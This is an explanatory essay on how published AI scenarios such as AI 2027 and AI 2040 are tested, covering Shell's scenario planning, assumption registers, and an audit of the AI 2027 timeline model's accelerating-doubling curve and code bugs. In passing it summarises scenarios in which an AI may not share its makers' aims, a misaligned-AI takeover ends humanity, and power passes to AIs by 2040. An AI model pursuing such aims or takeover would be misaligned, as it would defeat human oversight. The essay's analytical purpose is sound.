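# Scenario scrutiny: how published AI scenarios are tested, and whether this is becoming a field

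## What a published AI scenario is and what it means to scrutinise one

An AI scenario is a concrete, dated, step-by-step account of one way the development of artificial intelligence could go, including which company builds what and when, how governments respond, and how it ends. Forecasters and think tanks have published several since 2025. The best known is *AI 2027*, which has had millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of a podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Scenario scrutiny is the practice of testing such accounts. It is needed partly because a long story full of dates and numbers can persuade people without being likely, and readers who come away with a strong impression often have little idea which parts to doubt.

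### Forecasts, scenarios and scenario planning

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when to expect it, in a form that can be checked against what later happens. A scenario describes one way the event could come about and what could follow. Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a strategy under uncertainty, in which planners test the strategy against several contrasting futures without offering any of them as the prediction.

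The expectation that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems can take all three forms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, gave it as a forecast in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up. His median for full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028, meaning he thought it as likely as not to have happened by then. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents it as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold. OpenBrain's staff cannot tell whether the system shares their aims, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

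For the third form, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, turned automated research into a yes-or-no question (do AI agents speed up the whole research process at least threefold?) and combined it with eight others, such as whether a binding international agreement on AI exists. The nine questions allow 512 combinations, which the team narrowed to the five distinct futures in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), including some in which AI capabilities level off.

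Each form has a drawback. Kokotajlo's median is easy to score but doesn't cover who gets there first or what they do next. A story includes that detail but leaves out the probabilities; as the AI Futures Project's own writers concede, nobody can comfortably write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board). A set of futures avoids committing to one path but quickly becomes too large to manage. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, already has nine futures after combining three arrival times for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. The group also uses "scenario" more loosely than most readers would, to mean any combination of settings, with or without a narrative.

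A set of scenarios can also be quantitative. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ran one economic model three times with different assumptions about AI progress. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted the middle case, but public opinion is no reason to think that case more probable.

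### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for readability. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented this descriptive scenario as their best guess and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By April 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, China has stolen a copy, and research is accelerating on both sides. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain continues with a system it has reason to distrust. In the "race" ending it continues, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending a very small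 group of people keeps control of the AI, and their power is irreversible. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They added the second, more hopeful ending only after finishing the first. The text drew on comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play companies and governments in an unfolding crisis. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's minds on a forecast that matters to the plot, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

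*AI 2040: Plan A* followed on 9 July 2026, with Larsen as lead author alongside Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. It is prescriptive, and the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* describes the story as what the authors think should happen. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, without which companies would have built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2030. According to Alexander's plain-language guide, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human geniuses, and use those systems to work on safety until superintelligence arrives in 2040.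 The authors again drew on tabletop exercises, and on conversations with policymakers and with experts at AI companies. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asks critics to judge the plan against the best existing alternatives rather than against an ideal world without hard choices. A day after the launch, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, called for competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive, on options such as an indefinite halt or a single international AI project.

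*AI 2040* is only partly prescriptive. It recommends that governments adopt its plan, though it says outright that it doesn't expect them to, and it presents what happens after adoption as prediction. Alexander says the plot makes America wise by narrative fiat, while every other country behaves as it really would, which includes cheating when that is to its advantage. A critic who objects that no American president would act like this is therefore disputing a deliberate assumption, whereas the objection that China would find a way around the inspections challenges a forecast.

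### Where the genre comes from

Scenario planning came into business largely through the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led the work there through the 1970s, described it in *Scenarios* (1985). Shell had been planning from six-year forecasts. Wack objected that managers trust forecasts because they are usually right, but that they fail when the world changes, which is when they matter most. He and his colleagues at Shell's French company tried the scenario methods of the American strategist Herman Kahn on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios did not help with any decision.

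The team's scenarios improved once it studied the oil-producing countries one by one. It found that none had both large reserves and a need for the money that producing at full capacity would bring, which made a supply squeeze almost inevitable. In September 1972 Wack's group showed top management one family of scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975 (the real one came in the autumn of 1973) and a second family in which there was enough oil despite these constraints.

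Wack's team wrote one scenario in that second family in order to discredit it. Many Shell managers assumed that demand would keep growing and supply would keep up. The planners worked out what would have to happen for that to be true and found that it required three miracles. Explorers would have to make very large finds in every oil province at once, though Shell's own staff gave each province only about a 30 per cent chance. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in all of just three provinces would be less than 3 per cent. Producing countries would have to happily drain their reserves to suit their customers. And because there would be no spare capacity anywhere, there would have to be no wars, accidents or surges in demand.

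Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. Wack concluded that the planners should aim to change how managers saw the world, rather than to produce a good document. According to a Harvard Business Review retrospective (2013), the practice was never really about predicting the future.

In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, which grew out of a workshop on writing short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year. He argued that most stories, unlike reality, are worked out backwards from an ending the author has already picked. He expected events to diverge from his account quickly, and wrote that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should produce an equally detailed account of their own from 2021 that had done better. The 2025 prize for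 alternative scenarios is the same challenge with a cash reward. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judged that the 2021 post had got nearly everything right apart from some dates and a few misses, though he was hardly neutral, since he was introducing a scenario he had co-written with Kokotajlo.

### Two meanings of "scenario scrutiny"

In the wide sense, scenario scrutiny means testing a published scenario. The AI Futures Project gave the phrase a narrower meaning in its October 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. Proposals that sounded fine in the abstract can turn out to be slogans, or to depend on a government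 ignoring its own incentives. If the writer can't find any plausible scenario in which the policy helps, that is a serious warning, but finding one is much weaker evidence in the policy's favour. The post compares such a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is sensible to demand but not enough reason to award the contract. Shell's three-miracles scenario tested a business plan in the same way, though it wasn't called scenario scrutiny.

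Someone else needs to test a scenario written to try out a favourite policy, because whoever writes it also chooses the world in which the policy has to succeed, and can choose one that favours it. In its post, the AI Futures Project acknowledges another problem, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic: people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, and someone who has just spent a year writing a story can imagine it more easily than almost anyone else. *AI 2040* began as its authors' test of their own recommendations, and outside critics have since scrutinised the scenario itself.

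Scenario planning differs from both kinds of scrutiny, as a proposed US–China deal on AI shows. Scenario planners would ask how the deal fares if AI progress is fast or slow, and if safety turns out easy or hard, and they might drop it for an alternative that does acceptably in every case. Scrutiny in the narrow sense requires one believable history in which the two countries sign, keep to the terms and end up better off. Scrutiny in the wide sense means testing whether the history that Larsen and his co-authors wrote is coherent. A deal could pass the narrow test and still be a bad choice for a planner if it works only in an unlikely world.

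### The order of work

Testing a published scenario works best in a certain order, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. The critic first establishes what the scenario claims and which assumptions its conclusion rests on. This step alone rules out some criticism of *AI 2027*, which added a correction in November 2025 because so many readers had taken its title as a firm date. The critic next examines the models and numbers behind the story, which in both scenarios are in long technical supplements that most readers never open. The last step is to ask how likely the whole chain of events is, since each event can be believable while the story as a whole is improbable, as Shell's planners showed with their oil provinces.

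After that, the critic can turn to the policy, if there is one, and to how governments and companies behave in the scenario. Writing a rival scenario from the same starting facts tests whether the published ending necessarily follows from them. The critic can score the scenario against events only after some of its dates have passed. The effects of publication are separate from accuracy. Wack judged his own scenarios by whether managers acted on them, and a scenario that reaches a vice president might change the events it describes.

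How much each step can show depends on the kind of scenario. *AI 2027* makes many dated predictions, so critics can do much of their work by checking them against events. *AI 2040* is much harder to test this way. It does not predict that the United States and China will sign a deal, so the lack of one would not prove it wrong, and its predictions about life under the deal would stay untested. Scrutiny of a prescriptive scenario like this depends almost entirely on examining its models and judging whether its actors are believable.

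## Establishing what the scenario claims and what it rests on

To test a scenario, a critic has to know what its authors meant by each part. Some sentences are predictions, and others are recommendations. Some scenes only illustrate how a general mechanism might look in one particular case. Authors also include some details that they dislike, because the story wouldn't be believable without them.

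*AI 2040* contains all four. The American offer of a deal in 2029 is a recommendation, while the 50 per cent growth in real GDP in 2032 is a prediction about what happens under the deal. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, identifies a clear concession to realism. American adults receive a dividend, funded by fees on computing power and robots, that rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this "a concession to political reality" and do not think it fair. One illustration is a scene in which American regulators want to ban a training method that their Chinese counterparts consider fine. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, and they yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts it too.

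The label determines which objections are worth making. Five of the plan's authors put the chance that governments will adopt it at between 3 and 15 per cent, so a critic who says adoption is unlikely is agreeing with them. A better objection is that adopting the plan would do harm, or that another plan would do more good. An objection to an illustration should address the mechanism it illustrates. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* does this with the telephone scene, arguing that the scene reduces the deal to a transparency mechanism and leaves the rest to brute bargaining. That objection would still apply if the scene were rewritten so that diplomats settled the matter by letter, whereas a complaint that presidents don't negotiate like this would not.

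Even a careful reader can mistake whose estimate a figure is and what it measures. Hamamoto's guide originally gave 42 per cent as the team's estimated chance of success. The figure is the median estimate of one author, Eli Lifland, for the chance of a "great future" if the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. As Hamamoto explains in a correction, the chance that the plan happens at all is a separate estimate of 3 to 15 per cent.

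### Modal and median dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* needs a label too. It was the authors' modal, or most likely, year for AGI, and their medians were later. Mode and median come apart whenever a forecast is skewed to the right, as forecasts of new technology usually are, because an invention can't arrive before today but can be decades late. This made-up forecast has that shape:

| Year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
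|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| 2032 | 5% | 75% |
| 2033 | 5% | 80% |
| Later | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, the year in which the running total passes 50 per cent. If the average arrival year in the last row is 2045, the mean is about 2032. A forecaster with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at better than two to one that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

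Suppose that 2028 begins without AGI. Our forecaster had given that outcome a 70 per cent chance, and a sceptic had given it 95 per cent. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic, but only by about 58 to 42.

Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* has this shape. He gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The probability takes seven years to rise from 25 to 50 per cent and another eleven to reach 75.

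Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguished the mode from the median themselves in a note added on 22 November 2025, which links to an explanation of right-skewed histograms. The title year dates from when they started writing, when Kokotajlo put roughly even odds on events moving that fast or faster. According to Hamamoto, by the time they finished the scenario, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035, so 2027 was no longer any author's median.

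The 2040 in the later title is the year in which a recommended policy lets superintelligence arrive. The year to compare with 2027 is 2030, when AI research becomes fully automated in the authors' scenario if nobody intervenes. The team's default date therefore moved back by three years, not the thirteen a reader would infer from the titles alone.

### Recommendation or forecast

Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise *AI 2040*, thinks that its readers have no good way to tell the labels apart. In his critique, *Selective Optimism*, he describes the scenario as an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He grants that this format can show how the details of a good future fit together. But readers can't tell which details the authors want and which they have merely conceded. (His other objections concern the story's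 emphasis on racing with China and its sharp takeoff.)

Ngo's most obvious example is the ending. The 2038 chapter is titled "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), followed by "Beginning to Trust AIs" in 2039 and "Passing the Torch to AIs" in 2040. Ngo finds this extremely abrupt and would want a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to one in so little time. He can't work out why the authors chose this ending. It may be the best future they can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought would be easiest to sell.

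Ngo has the same trouble with "five centuries in five years", a phrase the authors use to show that a slowdown still leaves room for enormous progress. He doubts that anybody wants five centuries of scientific advance in five years, even people who campaign for faster AI. If the authors answer that a slower pace isn't politically feasible, Ngo argues, they have made a political choice about how much to hope for and ended up advocating faster change than almost anyone else endorses. He worries that opponents can now portray even staunch safety advocates as wanting rapid progress.

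Ngo also advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on should depend on factors such as progress in alignment research and how citizens vote. He expected that, with 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by that year. Axios' *First look* (2026), the first news report on the scenario, summarized it as "slow everything down" and a delay of superintelligence until 2040. The report kept the date, as Ngo had feared, but did not present it as a deadline for handing over power.

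The AI Futures Project's answer is the rule on the scenario's front page, which is that it recommends adopting the plan and predicts what follows. This works for predictions about GDP or smuggled chips, but it works badly for the handover, which regulators in the story choose to allow. Their choice comes after adoption, so the rule makes it a prediction, yet it is also a step in the recommended plan. Alexander's distinction in Astral Codex Ten between a wise America and a realistic rest of the world doesn't answer Ngo's question either, which is whether the authors consider a 2040 handover good or just the best available option.

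In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the authors would prefer a slower handover. If he is right, they chose the date for realism and could have said so in a footnote. According to Mowshowitz, many readers reported struggling with the same problem, and Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz still defends the format, arguing that a story has to follow one path and that if the authors had left out the dates, critics would have mocked them for that first.

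### An assumption register for *AI 2040*

After labelling the text, the critic lists its assumptions and looks for the load-bearing ones, whose failure would change the ending. To find them, the critic replaces one assumption, keeps the others and follows the story through. Larsen has done this for parts of his own scenario. In *AI 2040*, work on more powerful models resumes in January 2030, once governments are confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Larsen says that this date isn't load-bearing, because the governments could extend the pause until they were confident. He considers the assumption that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible to be somewhat load-bearing. If they never could, the pause would have no natural end, and the plan would start to resemble the indefinite halt that its authors decided against.

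Authors have a harder time noticing assumptions they all share, and outside readers can help. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Mowshowitz quotes, listed four: AI progress is extremely rapid, alignment is very difficult at present, AI can readily replace human inputs in the economy, and the world is governed well. Masley was agnostic about these, but once he granted them, he was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, does not accept the assumption that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, and found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

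The scenario also assumes that the deal lasts. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), points out that the scenario's own analysis gives the deal a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. The story therefore follows the more favourable of two roughly equally likely outcomes.

The authors published their assumptions in a supplement, and Larsen has invited others to write scenarios that vary anything in it. A register puts assumptions into a form that somebody else can check. A short one for *AI 2040* might look like this:

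| Claim | Type | Evidence | Load-bearing? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a deal, companies build superintelligence around 2030 | Prediction | The authors' forecasts, which allow 1 to 10 years for smarter-than-human AI | The exact year, no; arrival within a decade or so, yes | Automated research that fails to speed up AI progress |
| The United States proposes a deal in 2029 | Recommendation | The case for the plan; the authors don't expect it to happen | Yes | A better plan, or good reason to think that seeking a deal does harm |
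| China accepts | Prediction | Beijing's likely fears of unrest, rogue AI and American dominance | Yes | Beijing refusing a serious offer with inspections on both sides |
| After a year, neither side can hide more than about 1% of AI computing power | Prediction | There are few chip factories, and large data centres are conspicuous | Yes, jointly with the next row | A survey that finds several times as much |
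| A hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage | Prediction | The authors' model of covert projects, on which the team's intuitions differed | Yes | A way to train frontier AI on modest hardware |
| A tenfold cut in research computing power makes takeoff about six times slower | Prediction | The authors' modelling, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 | The exact factor, no; a large slowdown, yes | Laboratories with a tenth of the chips improving almost as fast |
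| The deal holds until 2040 | Prediction, at close to even odds | The authors' analysis of how deals decline | Yes | Either government expelling inspectors or walking out |
| Work on stronger models resumes in January 2030 | Illustration | None needed | No, according to Larsen | Nothing that would affect the ending |
| GDP grows by about 50% in 2032 | Prediction | The authors' economic model, whose figures they call uncertain | For safety, no; for public support, partly | Years of widespread automation with ordinary growth |

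Filling in a row often reveals a problem before any checking begins. For instance, the figure of 98.5 per cent for traceable chips comes from Alexander's guide, while in the scenario itself no more than about 1 per cent of computing power stays hidden. Hamamoto, who had conflated the two, now advises citing them separately. Nobody can tell from either figure whether the plan works without an estimate of what a project could do with the hidden chips, so the two rows on hidden computing power belong together.

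The authors have since changed one recommendation. The scenario puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but in August 2026 they wrote that it might be good to start at home and expand from there. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The authors evidently think the plan can survive the change, which suggests that it never depended on the order. A register therefore needs to give the date of the version it describes, particularly since the authors were still correcting the scenario in late September.

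### Details that carry no weight

Critics are drawn to whatever looks most absurd, and in *AI 2040* that is often the economics. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) seriously doubts that GDP could grow by half in a year, and this makes him wonder about the rest of the scenario. He brings up a courtroom doctrine under which jurors who catch a witness lying about one material fact may disregard the rest of the testimony.

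The doctrine makes sense for witnesses because one lie is evidence about their honesty. A bad number in a scenario is mainly evidence against the model that produced it, so it should cast doubt on whatever else depends on that model. The dividend, at least at the size described, depends on 50 per cent growth, and the authors count on it to help keep the deal stable, but chip tracing doesn't need that growth. Pethokoukis's doubt is therefore relevant to the plan's politics but has little bearing on its inspections. Mowshowitz also finds the economic projections too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much weaker growth.

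Another objection in Mowshowitz's collection comes from Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia, so that each side's data centres are within the other's military reach and a government that breaks the deal could lose them. The choice of Canada matters little. The plan needs a country that is exposed to American force and willing to host Chinese data centres, and Corbitt's objection becomes serious if there isn't one.

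Authors can save critics some of this trouble in a few words, as the remark about the unequal dividends does. Supplements can hold the full reasoning, but most readers won't see a label that appears only there. It also helps when authors state their confidence, especially if they do so separately for a conclusion and the numbers behind it. Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in his precise estimates for the different plans, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than sabotaging China, using the top laboratory's lead to work on safety, or racing ahead.

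Critics should test Lifland's claim rather than simply accept it, since authors could call any number unimportant after somebody has shown it to be wrong. It can be checked against his colleagues' estimates, which Hamamoto reports. The authors individually put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, at 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A and 10 to 55 per cent in a race at nearly full speed. The lowest figure for Plan A is well above the highest for the race, so Plan A ranks higher whichever author one believes, although all of them helped write the plan.

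Comparing Plan A with an indefinite halt is harder, because the authors say a halt might be better and Lifland's table has no figures for it. They say the choice depends on how long a deal between the United States and China would last and how difficult alignment is. A critic with limited time would do better to start with those two questions than with the growth rate in 2032.

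## Checking the models and numbers behind the story

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both depend heavily on when AI takes over AI research, and both rely on a computer model for that date. A critic audits such a model by rebuilding it from the published description and code, then changing one input at a time to find the few that change the result. Running the model backwards in time shows whether it matches the recent past. The hardest part is working out how much of the conclusion comes from the data and how much comes from the type of curve the modellers chose to fit to it.

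The best-known audit is by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the *AI 2027* timeline model in his spare time and published a long critique in June 2025. The AI Futures Project paid him $500 for the mistakes he found. It published its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

### How the *AI 2027* timeline model worked

The model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It started from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, beyond which its success rate falls below a chosen level. At an 80 per cent success rate,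 the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and every four months from 2024.

A forecaster picks the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, counts the doublings between 15 minutes and that length, and multiplies by the time per doubling. They then add some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and bring the date forward because AI will be speeding up the research. The code repeats this many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, thought six weeks would be enough.

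The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version. It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, then added estimates for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job.

Titotal objected mainly to how the forecasters modelled the time per doubling. They gave 45 per cent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

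### Doublings that keep getting faster

Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The second then takes 4.5 months, the third 4.05, and so on. The total is a geometric series:

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into the first 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the last, with *d* below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after *t* ÷ (1 − *d*) months, whatever its starting value.

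The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes five months. It assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months needed, constant doubling | Months needed, accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | about 6 weeks | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | about 130 years | 100 | 44 |
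| 40 | about 140 million years | 200 | 49 |

The accelerating curve makes some large disagreements matter much less. Lifland's ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks, a difference of just over six doublings. Those doublings would take 31 months at five months each, but about eight months on the accelerating curve.

The starting point matters just as little. Lowering it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, which would take 15 years at a constant five months each. On the accelerating curve, they delay the six-week horizon by only 17 months. When a Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the published code, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

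Lifland replies that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also have a much slower first doubling. An AI with a horizon of one millisecond is about 20 doublings short of 15 minutes. On the same curve, its next doubling would take about 40 months instead of five, and its horizon would take more than 33 years to become infinite. This is a good reply to the nanosecond example, but it gives no reason to think that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The result depends heavily on that percentage. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months if the reduction is 5 per cent, and after 25 months if it is 20 per cent. The original model used 10 per cent in every accelerating run, with no range around it.

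### Whether the data could settle the shape

METR's data could hardly have determined the ratio. The two curves in the table are less than five months apart after five doublings, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy measurements, but 56 months apart after 20. A long extrapolation depends mostly on how sharply the curve bends, and a handful of data points can show roughly where the curve is now and how steep it is but reveal little about the bend.

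Titotal showed this by fitting two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points then available. Both fitted about equally well. The accelerating curve reached infinity by 2030. The other also grew faster than exponentially but never became infinite, and it gave a horizon of a few months at the same date. He then drew six curves, each based on a plausible story about which data points to trust, and they predicted superhuman coders in anything from under a year to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited its own blog.

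Other researchers have since found that METR's data could also fit a plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and found it about as well supported as an exponential one. On this account, the gains from larger models and more data had already levelled off, and the recent growth came from teaching models to reason step by step, which would level off too. The models that METR had evaluated by April 2026 were still on the fast trend, which counts against an early plateau but can't rule out a later one. The horizons themselves are also estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) checked these measurements, which are used as given in the forecasting models, by reproducing METR's plot from the public data and fitting new statistical models to it.

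Since the data are inconclusive, the AI Futures Project relies on a theoretical argument. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length might succeed at least 80 per cent of the time however long the task, and its horizon would then be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have become faster than exponential. Lifland adds that very long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that acquires those skills should improve at all such tasks at once.

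The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins. Lifland's intuition, from coding projects he has worked on, is that the bend becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He tried to put numbers on this without looking at what they implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a ratio of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. He concluded that the model's curve bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept it, with a ratio of 0.92, because he hadn't found a better curve that was equally simple. The model's most influential number is therefore one forecaster's judgement about how hard projects feel. He is open about this, but a reader who sees METR's data points plotted under a curve would probably assume the curve came from the data.

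### What the critique found in the code

Running the model backwards exposed a simple bug. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor for help from AI, about 1.1 in early 2025, where 1 means no help. When titotal traced the factor back to 2022, it fell to around 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate between the amounts by which the factor exceeds 1, but it interpolated between the factors themselves. The factor for a superhuman coder was 8.5, so halfway there the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, instead of the intended 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The model therefore greatly overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder existed. Fixing this error made the median date nine months later.

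The fix also made the accelerating curve fit METR's past data much better and the constant curve fit it worse. The AI Futures Project calls the good fit partly luck, because it hadn't run this test before publishing.

Titotal found further problems by comparing the write-up with the code. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, which differed considerably from the curve's. The forecasters had also guessed the highest score AI could reach, because early data from an S-shaped curve isn't enough to estimate where it will flatten. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data anyway, the fitted curve implied that AI was already near its maximum, below the level of the best humans, which he didn't believe either. The AI Futures Project defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but clarified the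 text. It basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and later removed it.

The best-known graph from *AI 2027* was an illustration, not output from the model. Each doubling in it was supposed to get 15 per cent easier, and its code had a separate bug. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had both shared versions of it when new AI systems landed near the line. The AI Futures Project apologised for the bug but thinks titotal makes too much of the graph. It argues that a typical run of the real model had lower horizons in 2025, so the new systems would have looked like even stronger evidence for short timelines. That may be true, but people who saw the graph were still judging the forecast by how well the data fitted an illustration instead of the model's output.

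The critics Titotal and Peter Johnson each received $500. After the AI Futures Project addressed the problems they had raised and a few it found itself, Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

### What the corrections could not decide

Titotal called the model bad and argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a record of matching data. He declined to offer an alternative. Lifland replied that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. He argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming some timeline, even if they refuse to think about AI. He would rather combine intuition with a flawed model than use intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027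 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz attributed much of the dispute to differing views of how closely a model should match the past, and thought titotal sometimes asked for too much.

If debugging a model lowers its forecast from 55 to 30 per cent, the model was never good evidence for 55 per cent. But a 30 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 is still alarming, and the critique doesn't show that the true figure is lower. An audit can show that a model doesn't support a date, or that a precise-looking number was a guess, but not that the date is wrong, because people can reach a correct conclusion with a bad model. It also doesn't test the parts of a scenario that don't depend on the model. For example, titotal's critique doesn't address whether OpenBrain's AI would turn against the company or whether China would steal it.

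### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing people. The model still uses METR's trend to date the first stage, but it now also tracks computing power, the number of researchers and the diminishing returns to research.

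With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings accelerated and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 came from assuming that AI would speed up research less early on. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for another year, and so did recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments. Updated estimates of various inputs made up the rest. Only about 0.6 years came from evidence that time horizons had grown more slowly than expected, so the modellers' revised judgements contributed far more to the change than new evidence did.

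The new model also contains a similar accelerating series, in the takeoff after AI has automated research. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which again leads to infinite speed in a finite time. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20 per cent longer than the last, so they can't produce a runaway by themselves, though they can in 38 per cent of the simulations.

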